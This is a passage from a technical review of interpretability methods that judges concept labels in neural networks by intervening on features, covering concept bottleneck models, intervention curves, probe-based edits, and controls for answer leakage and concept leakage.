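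Σᵢ [ L_y(r(e(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_c(eⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

where L_y is the error in the answer, L_c is the error in a concept, and λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ approaches zero, the result is an ordinary network that ignores the concept labels. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

The table gives the errors before any correction. The knee figures are root mean squared errors in the grade, and the bird figures are the share of birds the model misidentified.

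| Training | What the head learns from | Knee error | Bird error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | true concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | predictions of a finished encoder | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | predictions of an encoder that is still learning | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | no concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The training scheme affects the gain from a correction because it determines which inputs the head has learned to use. An independently trained head was trained only on true concept values, so a correction brings its input closer to its training data. A sequential or joint head has adapted to the encoder's estimates. If the encoder rarely goes above 0.6 for some concept, the head may treat 0.6 as a clear "present", and a value of 1 is then outside the range it trained on. If the encoder predicts a concept poorly, the head will tend to give that concept little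 weight, so supplying the true value will change little.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced the last of these effects. They generated pictures of two types of cartoon robot, using a known rule that linked body parts to type. One relevant concept was whether the robot had knees, which the encoder could detect no better than chance. When the researchers forced the head to give knees no weight, the model became more accurate before any correction, since it no longer relied on a guess. But correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 percentage points to its accuracy, compared with about 8 for the unconstrained model.

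### Knees and birds

For the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues ranked the concepts by how much correcting each one alone helped on a validation set, then corrected them in that fixed order. Correcting the first two cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly worse than the others without corrections and the best of the three with all ten concepts corrected, as we would expect from how its head was trained.

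One joint model, the knee model, got slightly worse when the researchers replaced all its predicted concepts with the true values. They had trained it with λ = 0.01, which put little weight on matching its features to the labels, and they found that its features matched the true concepts less well. Corrections could also do harm in the exclusive-or network if f1 stored the opposite of its estimate of c1 and the later layers reversed it. The network's answers would be unchanged, with an accuracy of 0.74, but writing the true c1 into f1 would reduce accuracy to 0.10 because the later layers would reverse the true value too. The rise in the knee model's error is therefore useful evidence that the test can reject a label that doesn't fit.

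The head's architecture mattered too. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer head with a single linear layer, corrections helped less, although accuracy before correction was similar. They could not explain why.

In the bird experiment, the sequential and joint heads received unbounded scores rather than probabilities, so the researchers could not write in 0 or 1. They used the 5th percentile of each score's training values for "absent" and the 95th for "present". They also corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and took the groups in random order. Unlike the joint model, the independent and sequential models improved substantially, though only after several groups had been corrected. When Koh and colleagues trained another joint model whose head received probabilities, corrections worked better, but its starting error was higher (22.4% instead of 19.9%).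 At least part of the first joint model's failure therefore came from how the researchers wrote the values in.

The bird results are also optimistic because the "true" concept values were based on the species. The original annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the majority value for that species. If most crows were labeled as having black wings, all crows were given that label. A complete list of these values therefore contains a lot of information about the species. This makes it less impressive that Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, reduced the bird error to zero by correcting every concept. The knee concepts don't have this problem, since two X-rays with the same grade can have different concept values.

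In later work, the training scheme sometimes affected how a head responded to true values, but not always. Shin and colleagues also found that independent training generally gave the best response to corrections. On SkinCon, a set of skin images with medical concepts, corrections increased the average error under the other schemes. But Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, got similar results from all three schemes on artificial data and on chest X-rays.

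### Reading an intervention curve

Researchers usually present these results as an *intervention curve*, which plots task performance against the number of concepts corrected. The curve runs from the model's ordinary performance on the left to the head's performance on the true concepts on the right.

The exclusive-or network can serve as a small concept bottleneck model, with f1 and f2 as its concepts. Its curve has three points:

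| Order of correction | None | One | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 first | 0.74 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| f2 first | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Every row starts and ends at the same values, and only the middle value depends on the order of correction. Correcting f2 gains 0.06 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, because once f1 is corrected, a wrong f2 can no longer cancel a wrong f1. The size of a step in the curve therefore depends on both the concept being corrected and what the researcher has already corrected, so a small step doesn't mean that the head makes little use of that concept.

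The order in which concepts are corrected can make a large difference. On the birds, Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 concepts in random order to halve the error, but only 12 when they started with the concepts the model was least certain about. Two models' curves are therefore comparable only if the corrections follow the same order. An order that depends on the correct answer is a bad choice for testing a label, because the order itself brings in information about that answer. *Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023) uses such an order, called Skyline, which always picks the correction that most raises the probability of the right answer. Skyline is still useful as an upper limit on how well a step-by-step strategy could choose corrections.

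A curve that levels off early may only mean that the list of concepts is incomplete. On SkinCon, about 29% of answers were still wrong after Shin and colleagues had corrected every concept. They reproduced this effect with artificial data, where the error stayed at about 13% when they hid half the concepts that determined the answer and fell to zero when they hid none.

Skirzyński and colleagues show the same thing with robots labeled by a known rule. When the model had the right concepts, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 91.8% after at most one correction per robot and to 92.0% after every correction. Another model had separate concepts for the foot shapes in its training data but none for whether a foot was pointed or flat, and 40% of the test robots had feet of a new shape. With every concept corrected, its accuracy was 92% on robots with familiar feet but 77% on the others, because the corrections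 could not tell it whether a new foot was pointed or flat.

The form of the concepts also affects the shape of the curve. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a steady rise for models trained with a penalty on the information their concepts carry. Models with strictly yes-or-no concepts started much lower and improved slowly over the first few corrections, but ended with high accuracy. Corrections can also lower accuracy. When Skirzyński and colleagues used an image-and-text model to label the training concepts, supplying the true values reduced accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Rounding the model's own predictions to 0 or 1 reduced accuracy by a similar amount, so most of the loss came from discarding extra information in the unrounded values (concept leakage).

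Some newer models make it harder to attribute a gain to one concept. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), correcting one concept also changes the model's estimates of the others. This is useful when corrections are hard to obtain, and it helped the model reach more than 90% accuracy on a bird task with an incomplete set of concepts. But the gain from one correction includes the effects of several changed features, so the ceiling for correcting a single feature no longer applies.

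### Imperfect corrections and shuffled concepts

Intervention curves normally assume that every correction is right. Skirzyński and colleagues also simulated an expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time. Accuracy rose from 84.5% to 88.6% when the expert made at most one correction per robot, but only to 86.0% when the expert replaced every concept. This is presumably because many of the model's predictions were better than the expert's.

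*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found that participants' changes to the concepts often made them more accurate without a matching improvement in the answers. Experts' changes lowered task accuracy overall. We therefore can't use the average gain from perfect corrections to predict what will happen when people choose which concepts to change.

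Wrong values can also serve as a control. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a model that compares concepts in an image with concepts in the name of each possible category. They added a fixed amount to the feature for every concept that an object detector had marked as present. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1%. The edit corrected 41% of the wrong answers and made 2.7% of the right answers wrong.

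Shi and colleagues then shuffled which concept went with which feature, while keeping the number of edits per image the same. Accuracy was 81.1%, slightly below its starting level. On birds, the correct pairing raised accuracy from 76.5% to 83.2%, and the shuffled one lowered it to 53.5%. So the improvement depended on matching each concept to its own feature, and a general increase in activation can't explain it.

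However, when the researchers labelled the training images, they asked the detector only about concepts associated with each image's correct category. If they labelled the test images the same way, every concept marked as present hinted at the answer. Shuffling would remove both the hint and the match, so this control can't separate their effects.

### Ordinary networks

Most networks have no features reserved for concepts. Koh and colleagues doubted that a probe would solve this problem, because a probe that predicts a concept well doesn't tell the researcher how to change that concept alone. Laguna and colleagues proposed a way to do it in any trained network. They first train a probe g to predict the concepts from the activations h at some layer, using a small set of examples with known concepts. For each test input, they then search for a nearby activation from which the probe predicts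 the true values:

h̃ = argmin over h′ of [ κ L_c(g(h′), c) + d(h, h′) ]

The first term is the probe's error on the supplied concepts c, and d is the distance from the original activation. κ sets the balance between the two and was 0.8 in the main experiments. The search starts from h and takes many small gradient steps. It extends the single step that Giulianelli and colleagues used in their LSTM and adds a penalty for moving too far. The remaining layers r then continue from h̃. To correct only some of the concepts, the researcher fills in the rest of c with the probe's own predictions.

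Laguna and colleagues define the *intervenability* of a network as the average fall in its task loss:

intervenability = E[ L_y(r(h), y) − L_y(r(h̃), y) ]

The average covers both the inputs and the choice of concepts to correct. This measure is the gain, calculated as a fall in loss instead of a rise in score. The two can differ, since loss also falls when a network becomes more confident in answers that were already right. Laguna and colleagues also plotted intervention curves with AUROC on the vertical axis. AUROC measures how well the network ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, and is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

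Several ordinary networks improved without retraining, including networks trained on artificial data, on photographs of animals and birds, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. The artificial data give the cleanest evidence. Each example had its own values for 30 concepts, and in the main version these values alone determined the answer. Supplying the concept values helped the network, even though it had learned only from the answers, but it helped a concept bottleneck model more. The animal and bird results are weaker evidence because the concept values again came from the species.

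The chest X-ray models did not benefit from corrections. Laguna and colleagues used two hospital collections, in which the task was to decide whether an X-ray showed any finding and the concepts were 13 individual labels such as edema and fracture. They suggest that the models may not have relied strongly on these concepts. This is plausible, and the lack of improvement is stronger evidence than usual because a single finding, such as a fracture, settles the answer. A network that used its fracture feature to represent fractures should have improved a lot when given the correct value. The models may instead have learned general signs of abnormality that don't correspond to the individual findings.

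Poor probes could be at most part of the explanation. In the larger of the two collections, linear probes predicted the concepts with an average AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.72 for the artificial data, where the intervention did help. It is harder to rule out that the search changed the activations in ways that produced the intended probe output but had little effect on later layers, as with the inert probe directions that Emneby and colleagues found.

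On the animal photographs, corrections improved the untuned network when d was ordinary (Euclidean) distance, but slightly lowered its AUROC when d was cosine distance, which compares the directions of two activations and ignores their lengths. The network and the concepts were the same, so the difference came from how the researchers wrote the values in. Gains were larger with a nonlinear probe than with a linear one, and they also grew with κ. But on the artificial data, even κ = 0.4 moved many activations visibly outside their usual range. A single flat curve is therefore weak evidence against a label unless the researcher has tried other reasonable edits.

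A curve can also be flat because the concepts don't help to predict the answer. Laguna and colleagues note that a network should not depend on such concepts.

### Training a network to respond

Laguna and colleagues did get the chest X-ray models to respond, by retraining them. They left the layers before the edit unchanged and trained the layers after it to answer correctly from edited activations:

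r_new = argmin over r of E[ L_y(r(h̃), y) ]

During retraining, the models received the true values for a random half of the concepts. The retrained models improved visibly when given corrections and overtook the concept bottleneck models. In the larger collection, AUROC without corrections also rose, from 0.789 to 0.808.

This is a good result for a doctor who wants a model that takes corrections, as the researchers intended. But it changes what we can infer about a label from the gain. Suppose the later layers of the exclusive-or network used another copy of c1 instead of f1, so that correcting f1 left accuracy at 0.74. If a researcher retrained those layers on activations with the true c1 in f1, the layers could learn to use f1, and accuracy after a correction would rise to 0.90. This is the ceiling for a correct label, even though the original network never used f1.

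The gain after retraining may not even show that the original activations carried the concept. The edit writes the true value into h̃ by moving the activation in a direction that depends on that value. New layers could learn to recognise that movement even if the probe had been no better than chance. A researcher could check by repeating the retraining with a random probe. If the gain remained, it would be evidence that the information came from the edit. Whatever the result, a claim about the original network needs a test with its original later layers.

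The same caution applies to concept models that learn from simulated corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues started from a design that gives each concept two vectors, one for when it is present and one for when it is absent, and mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability. A correction sets that probability to 1 or 0. During training, they supplied the true values of a series of concepts and penalised wrong answers more heavily at the end of the series than at the start.

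The resulting model improved by about 10% on photographs of birds and celebrities after random corrections to about a quarter of the concepts. With many corrections in random order, it did better than the original design did when Skyline chose the order. Both models had the same architecture and concept labels, so the larger gain came from the training and is not evidence that the labels describe the new model's features more accurately. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues detected more concept leakage in the new model, and they warn that it also responds more strongly to deliberately false corrections.

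## Can performance rise for a reason other than the label being right?

Performance can rise even if the label is wrong, and this is harder to spot when the network has not been retrained. After retraining, the researcher at least knows that the network has changed and can easily discount the gain. Without retraining, the supplied truth may still reveal the answer, or the edit may favour a kind of output that happens to score well. Other edits might have worked just as well, or the researcher may have reported the best of many attempts. Each problem needs its own control, and a result can still be misleading after the experiment passes several of them.

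### When the truth gives away the answer

*Answer leakage* occurs when an intervention gives the network the answer by a route other than the labelled feature's proper role. The risk depends on how much the supplied true value reveals about the answer, which can be measured by how accurately someone could answer knowing only that value. In the exclusive-or task this accuracy is 0.50, because y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever c1 is. If the task were c1 AND c2, it would be 0.75, because the answer is always 0 when c1 = 0 and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when c1 = 1. In subject–verb agreement it is 1.00, because the verb takes the same number as the subject.

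If an edit had nothing to do with the subject and only raised the scores of plural verbs whenever the correct verb was plural, it would still look like a perfect correction on an agreement test. The 2018 LSTM experiment is open to this objection because the true value that Giulianelli and colleagues supplied was the number of the main verb. Comparing the gain with the ceiling doesn't help, because the ceiling is close to 100% whether the edit corrects the subject's number or supplies the correct verb.

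One reply is that the edit came well before the verb, and its effect passed through the LSTM's ordinary computation. If the edit had simply made singular or plural verbs more likely, it would probably also have disturbed the model's predictions for the next few words, but perplexity hardly changed.

A later study of the same LSTM gives them stronger support. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn. Two units were far more important than the rest when another noun came between subject and verb. One mattered only for plural subjects, and without it accuracy on sentences like "The boys near the car greet the guy" fell from 92.0% to 48.0%. The other mattered only for singular subjects, and without it accuracy on sentences like "The boy near the cars greets the guy" fell from 87.2%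 to 54.2%. So the network does carry the subject's number forward to the verb.

But Lakretz and colleagues also found that both units feed directly into the scores for verbs, with weights of opposite sign for singular and plural forms. So "the subject is plural" and "the coming verb should be plural" describe the same unit equally well, and the gain doesn't show which label is right. A researcher could test this by scoring something else that depends on the subject, such as whether the model continues "The boys hurt" with "themselves" or "himself". The 2018 result is good evidence that the LSTM uses number information, but only weak evidence that "subject" belongs in the label.

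Injected entities can leak in a less obvious way. The memory injections of Sakarvadia and colleagues used the matrix that GPT-2 uses to turn activations into word scores. Part of the injected vector can pass through the remaining layers unchanged. Ignoring the final rescaling of the activations, this part changes the score of a word v by

Δscore(v) = τ Σₜ uₜ · uᵥ

where τ is the strength of the injection, uᵥ is the output vector for v, and the sum runs over the tokens in the entity's name. Related words often have similar output vectors. Injecting "Mount Everest" could therefore raise "Himalayan" directly, without the model recalling where Everest is.

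One control is to inject a related entity with a different answer. If "Mont Blanc" raised "Himalayan" almost as much as "Mount Everest" did, the gain would come mostly from association. Another is to inject the answer itself at every layer and compare the results. An injected answer should still work at the last layer, because the model has nothing left to look up, but a true intermediate step should stop working when injected after the layers that recall the second fact. If "Mount Everest" works as well as "Himalayan" in the final layers, it is probably acting as a hint.

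The design of the exclusive-or task prevents the simplest kind of leakage. If the true c1 went straight to the output, accuracy would be 0.50, lower than with no edit. If information about y got into the edit, accuracy could rise above the ceiling of 0.90. For instance, if a researcher mistakenly chose whichever value of f1 made the network's answer correct, accuracy would be 1.00. The design no longer prevents leakage when the researcher supplies both bits, because together they determine the answer, much as complete lists of bird attributes do.

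### When the edit pushes every answer the same way

An edit can repair many errors without supplying any information about which answers are wrong. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied language models that write one wrong plus or minus sign in the middle of a long calculation. They replayed each model's own solution up to the sign and edited the activations there. Their direction d was the output vector for "−" minus the output vector for "+", adjusted for the model's final rescaling and set to length 1. At two late layers they changed the layer's output o to

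õ = o − α (o·d) d

Setting α = 1 removes the component along d. The effects were largest at α = 3. The table shows the results for integration by parts, a calculus method that introduces a minus sign each time it is applied.

| Model | Minus signs changed in wrong solutions | Correct minus signs broken | Correct plus signs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 69 of 91 | 86 of 114 | 79 of 85 |
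| Llama-3.3-70B | 21 of 26 | 24 of 24 | 0 of 46 |

The correction looks successful from the first column alone, and 67 of Mistral's 69 changes were repairs. But the true sign was plus in nearly all of those cases, so pushing away from minus was enough to produce it. On the correct solutions, the same edit broke 165 of Mistral's 199 correct signs, so it was not supplying the true sign in general.

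Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the direction represents "minus" and doesn't distinguish wrong minus signs from correct ones. That fits Llama, whose correct plus signs survived, but doesn't explain why Mistral lost its correct plus signs too. This may be because the formula multiplies the component along d by −2 at α = 3, so the edit reverses whichever sign the layer was supporting. If Mistral's late layers tend to support the sign the model is about to write, the edit would damage both correct plus signs and correct minus signs.

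Reversing a feature can look better than supplying its true value if the researcher tests only errors. In the exclusive-or network, reversing f1 on every input would repair every error but spoil every correct answer, so accuracy would fall from 0.74 to 0.26. Supplying the true c1 repairs only 69% of the errors (0.18 of the 0.26), but it spoils just 3% of the correct answers (0.02 of the 0.74). The control is to also test inputs that the network already gets right. A representative test set includes them, but a test on selected failures, such as some of the tests on two-step questions, does not.

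In the sign study, a random direction of equal size changed one sign in 4,215 tests on wrong solutions, and edits at layers with no proposed role had almost no effect. These controls show that the direction and the layers matter, but they can't show that the edit distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

A push towards one number can raise accuracy even on a complete test set if the network is too biased towards the other. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, found that the LSTM from the agreement experiments treats singular as a default. Its preference for a plural verb depends strongly on the subject, while its preference for a singular verb depends much less on it. Pushing every sentence towards plural might therefore have corrected some errors. However, Lakretz and colleagues found lower accuracy for singular subjects than for plural ones when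 a noun of the opposite number came in between, and a push towards singular might have helped in those cases. Running the 2018 intervention once with "singular" for every sentence and once with "plural" would show how much of the gain depended on using the correct labels.

The random-word control in the memory experiments is a small example of irrelevant edits improving performance. On GPT2-Large with the generated prompts, injecting common words raised the average probability of the correct answer for every type of word tested. The average increase ranged from 3.5% for conjunctions to 17.6% for a general list of frequent words. The correct answers had an average probability of 0.002 before the edits, and almost any disturbance that shifts probability away from the model's top predictions could help an answer that unlikely.

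### A better score from a value that is not true

Some features improve performance simply because a higher value is better for the task. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models to predict the next character in transcripts of human chess games. A probe on the larger model distinguished weak players (rated below 1550) from strong ones (above 2050) with 90.5% accuracy. This makes sense because a player's strength helps predict the next move.

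Karvonen then averaged the activations over 2,000 high-skill games and over 2,000 low-skill games, and took the difference between the two averages as a "skill" direction. The table gives the larger model's win rate over 5,000 games per condition against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, with draws counted as half a win.

| Starting position | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
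|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

A plausible explanation for the large gain on random positions is that random moves look like bad play, so the model continues as a weak player would. Karvonen's probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. Adding the skill direction overrode that estimate and recovered much of the model's ability.

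Adding skill made the model stronger and subtracting it made the model much weaker, which supports the label in one respect. But neither edit set skill to its true value. The transcript contained terrible moves, and adding skill pushed the model to continue as if the players were good. Karvonen also measured performance by counting wins, although the model was trained to predict human moves.

An oracle intervention would set the skill feature to the players' actual rating and measure how well the model predicted their moves. In a game between weak players, a high value should make the predictions worse, even if it would help the model win. If higher values always improved the score, that would show that the feature improves play, but not that the model had misjudged the players' skill.

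### When other edits work as well

A label often includes a claim about location, such as "these attention heads represent truthfulness". To support that claim, a researcher has to show that the same edit works less well elsewhere. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that this comparison can give opposite results depending on how the researcher makes the edits.

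Researchers tested Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, on 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. They trained a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones, and chose the 16 heads where the probes performed best. They then added the average difference between the activations for true and false answers at those heads. The model's own answers became more truthful while remaining informative. The same kind of edit at 16 randomly chosen sets of 16 heads had much less effect (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and often no noticeable effect.

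This looks like good evidence for the chosen heads. But if a head's activations barely differ between true and false answers, the average difference there is mostly noise, so the random heads received worse edits. Wang and Veitch therefore trained an edit for each set of heads. It added

(a·o) W b

to the running total at each layer, where o is the combined output of that layer's heads and W is the matrix that normally adds this output to the total. The training chose a, which sets the strength for each input, and b, which sets the direction and was zero outside the selected heads. The aim was to make true answers more probable relative to false ones.

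Training edits on the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training them on all the heads, but so did training them on many of the random sets. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them worked as well as training all the heads. None of the five had a high probing accuracy. They conclude that a successful edit on its own provides "little to no evidence" that a location encodes the behaviour.

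That conclusion is right for edits trained to produce the desired answers. Such training can build a route from a head to the output that the original network never used, much as retraining the later layers can. An oracle intervention has less freedom because the labelled quantity determines the value in advance. But a researcher restores some of that freedom by adjusting the direction, layer and strength until performance rises. The control therefore needs edits of equal quality at the other sites, because a poor edit at a random site proves little.

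*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) makes the related point that a successful edit doesn't show that the site is necessary for the behaviour or the best place to change it. Finding a second site where edits work refutes the claim that the information is in one place, but it need not refute a label, because networks can keep several copies of the same information, as the experiments with parse trees suggested.

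Directions raise the same question as sites. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained transformers on mixtures of two board games that used the same 8-by-8 board but different rules. They fitted separate probes for each game to predict whether a square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. They then added a probe's direction to the activations to make the model treat a square differently, and checked whether its predicted moves fitted the altered board. Directions from one game's probes worked almost as well in the other game as that game's own did. This was true even for classic Othello and a variant that deletes captured pieces, where matching directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.67. (A value of 1 means that two directions are identical, and 0 means that they are at right angles.)

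Chawla and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses one representation of the board for both games. They may be right, but a strong edit could produce the same result. They added each direction at all eight layers with a strength of 5, which they say they had not fully optimised. If two directions of equal length have a similarity of 0.67, an edit of strength 5 along one is also an edit of strength 3.35 along the other. If 3.35 is enough to change the board, the two edits will appear to work equally well.

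Lowering the strength until the matching direction begins to fail would make the comparison more sensitive. Another control would be an arbitrary direction with the same 0.67 similarity to the matching one. If it worked equally well, the success of the other game's probe would be weak evidence of shared representations.

Random directions are a much weaker control than a direction for some other real feature. In a space of n dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√n with any given direction. For a model with 4,096 activations per layer, that is about 0.016, so a random edit hardly changes anything the later layers use, and almost any meaningful direction will do better.

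Another experiment in *MetaOthello* uses a stricter control of this kind. The researchers identified a path through two layers that seemed to determine which game's rules the model applied when the moves so far were legal in both. On new sequences, steering this path in one direction raised the share of probability on moves legal only in classic Othello from 0.48 to 0.68, and steering it in the other lowered the share to 0.01. When they steered the second-ranked attention head in the same layer, the share stayed at 0.48. They used a direction learned specifically for that head, so the comparison avoids the flaw in Wang and Veitch's first test.

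### Deliberately wrong values

Writing a false value at the same site is often the most informative control, because it changes the content of the edit and almost nothing else. It is especially useful when the label predicts a specific mistake. Karvonen found a piece the chess model was about to move and erased it from the model's internal board by subtracting the probe's direction for that piece on that square. The transcript still implied the piece was there.

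Without the edit, only 40.5% of the larger model's moves were legal on the board with the piece missing, mostly because it moved that piece. The edit raised this to 92.0%. An edit that only discouraged the model from moving the piece would explain much of this increase. But only 85.4% of the edited model's moves were legal on the real board, so at least 6.6% were legal only if the piece was gone, such as moves that put another piece on its square. These moves are stronger evidence for the label than the overall success rate, because in them the model acted on the false board.

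### Choosing the best of many attempts

An edit usually has several settings, and trying many of them can produce a gain by chance. Suppose a researcher tests 20 settings on the same 200 inputs, and each setting changes 16 answers, with an even chance of correcting or spoiling each one. The best of the 20 will improve the score by about 7 answers on average, or 3.7 percentage points, but its expected gain on new inputs is zero.

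Choosing settings by their results matters most for small tests and small gains. Giulianelli and colleagues chose their step size "empirically", without saying which sentences they used, and the gain on their original sentences was only 3 out of 41. Karvonen tried a range of layers and strengths and reported the best results. Selection can't plausibly explain his rise from 16.7% to 43.2% over 5,000 games, but it could account for part of the rise from 69.6% to 72.3%, which is only about three standard errors.

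Held-out data remove this advantage. Agarwal and colleagues used 1,000 solutions to choose their layers and directions, and kept 2,253 for testing. They also published their predictions and pass marks before running the test set. In Gemma-3-27B, removing the sign component from five chosen layers reduced the lead of the written sign by 3.62 on the determinant errors they had used to choose the layers, and by 1.24 on new errors. The two sets may have differed in difficulty, but a drop this large shows why the first figure alone is a poor guide to the effect on new errors.

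The two Gemma layers chosen for the tests turned out to be a poor choice, and later data suggested a better pair. The researchers still scored the original pair against their published predictions, and Gemma narrowly missed four of its pass marks. Switching to the better pair would have required a third set of data.

### A set of controls for the exclusive-or network

The table shows the accuracy to expect from each control if f1 and f2 have the right labels and the edit works as intended. All the tests are run on inputs that were not used to choose the edit.

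| Test | Expected accuracy | What another result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Write the true c1 into f1 | 0.90 | Above 0.90, answer leakage |
| Write the true c1 into f1, only on inputs already answered correctly | 0.97 | Much lower, a general push or reversal |
| Write the false c1 into f1 | 0.10 | Near 0.74, the edit has little effect |
| Write another input's c1, chosen at random, into f1 | 0.50 | Near 0.90, the gain doesn't depend on the truth |
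| Write 1 into f1 on every input | 0.50 | Above 0.74, a general push |
| Write the answer y into f1 | 0.50 | Near 1.00, f1 leads straight to the output |
| Write the true c1 into f2 | 0.50 | Near 0.90, the choice of f1 doesn't matter |
| Make an equally large edit in a random direction | About 0.74 | Above 0.74, disturbance alone helps |

Writing the correct answer into f1 lowers accuracy because the later layers use it as c1 and combine it with f2, so the output is right only when f2 is 0. Few tests show so clearly whether a feature holds the labelled intermediate value or the answer itself. The same test can be run in any network where the answer and the labelled quantity take the same form.

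## What if the feature carries more information than its label says?

All of these controls change what the researcher writes into a feature. The overwritten value also matters, because it may have held information besides an estimate of the labelled quantity.

*Concept leakage* occurs when a learned feature carries task information beyond what its label says. Unlike answer leakage, which comes from the edit, concept leakage is already present in the trained network. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatments from biopsies, using concepts such as tumour grade, which is how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the concepts describes that. Training may therefore encode signs of spread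 in the tumour-grade feature. If a doctor then corrects the grade, this also erases the information about spread, and the recommendation can change for a reason unrelated to grade.

### How training hides information in a feature

A concept bottleneck model learns from two losses, one for the concepts and one for the answer. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the concept loss penalises a feature for missing information about its concept but not for containing other information. Even a feature that encoded the whole image would satisfy the concept loss. The answer loss rewards any information that improves the answer.

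An incomplete set of concepts makes leakage more likely, because the head can get the missing information only through leakage. When Parisini and colleagues removed some of the concepts from five datasets, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses artificial data in which the answer depends partly on the true concepts and partly on other information from the input, so researchers can control how much information there is to leak. A head that is too simple can also make leakage more likely. If the answer depends on a combination of concepts that a linear head can't compute, training may store that combination in the features.

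Weak concept supervision also leads to leakage. Parisini and colleagues found that jointly trained models leaked more when λ, the weight on the concept loss, was low. Raising λ reduced the leakage but never eliminated it. When λ was above about 10, some models learned the task poorly, and leakage sometimes rose again.

Continuous values also let a feature carry hidden information. A true concept is either 0 or 1, but a feature can take any value in between. A value of 0.1 might mean "absent, and the answer is 0", while 0.3 means "absent, and the answer is 1". If both values are rounded to 0, both count as correct. Unbounded scores leave more room for hidden information than probabilities do, and the models that used them leaked more even at their best setting of λ.

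Parisini and colleagues show the effect in a small task with two concepts, where the answer is y = c1 OR c2. Inputs with c2 but not c1 distinguish c1 from the answer, because c1 is 0 and y is 1. A feature that represents c1 should have similar values on these inputs and on other inputs without c1. In a model with strictly yes-or-no concepts and independent training, the values for c1 stayed close to the true 0s and 1s, apart from some uncertain cases near 0.5. In a jointly trained model with λ = 1, the values also varied with c2 and y, although rounding them gave essentially the same concept accuracy. With λ = 0.01, the values resembled the distribution of y more than that of c1, so the feature labelled "c1" had largely become a feature for y.

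### What a correction erases

Suppose a different training run gave the exclusive-or network an f1 that only takes the values 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Whether f1 is above or below 0.5 still matches c1 on 80% of inputs. But its distance from 0.5 now carries a separate estimate of the answer. The values 0.1 and 0.9 mean y = 1, and the values 0.4 and 0.6 mean y = 0. This estimate is right on 95% of inputs, independently of the other errors. The later layers use this estimate as the network's answer, so the network's accuracy is 95%, while its concept accuracies are still 80% and 90%.

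Now the researcher writes the true c1 into f1, as 0 or 1. This corrects c1 but erases the estimate of y. Both 0 and 1 are far from 0.5, so the network answers 1 every time and its accuracy falls to 0.50.

Parisini and colleagues measure this kind of failure with an *intervention score*:

S_int = A_ref − A_true

A_true is the accuracy of the model's own head when every concept is set to its true value. A_ref is the accuracy of a head of the same design trained on the true concepts. Using this reference keeps the score from counting errors as leakage when they come from a head that is too simple or a concept list that is too short. Lower scores are better. The leaky exclusive-or network scores 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50, and the original one scores 0.

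A real network can score badly even when its features predict their concepts almost perfectly. Parisini and colleagues picked pairs of models with nearly identical concept and task accuracies but different responses to corrections:

| Data | Type of feature and λ | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | S_int |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial table of numbers | probabilities, 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
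| Artificial table of numbers | unbounded scores, 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| Simple shapes | unbounded scores, 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Simple shapes | unbounded scores, 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| Coloured 3D objects | probabilities, 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Coloured 3D objects | probabilities, 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

Heads trained on the true concepts reached 100% in all three tasks. The scores therefore imply that the worse model in each pair got only about 70%, 86% and 33% of its answers right when given all the true concepts. In the third task, the corrections rarely switched a concept between present and absent. They mostly replaced values that were already on the correct side with exact ones, and two thirds of the answers became wrong.

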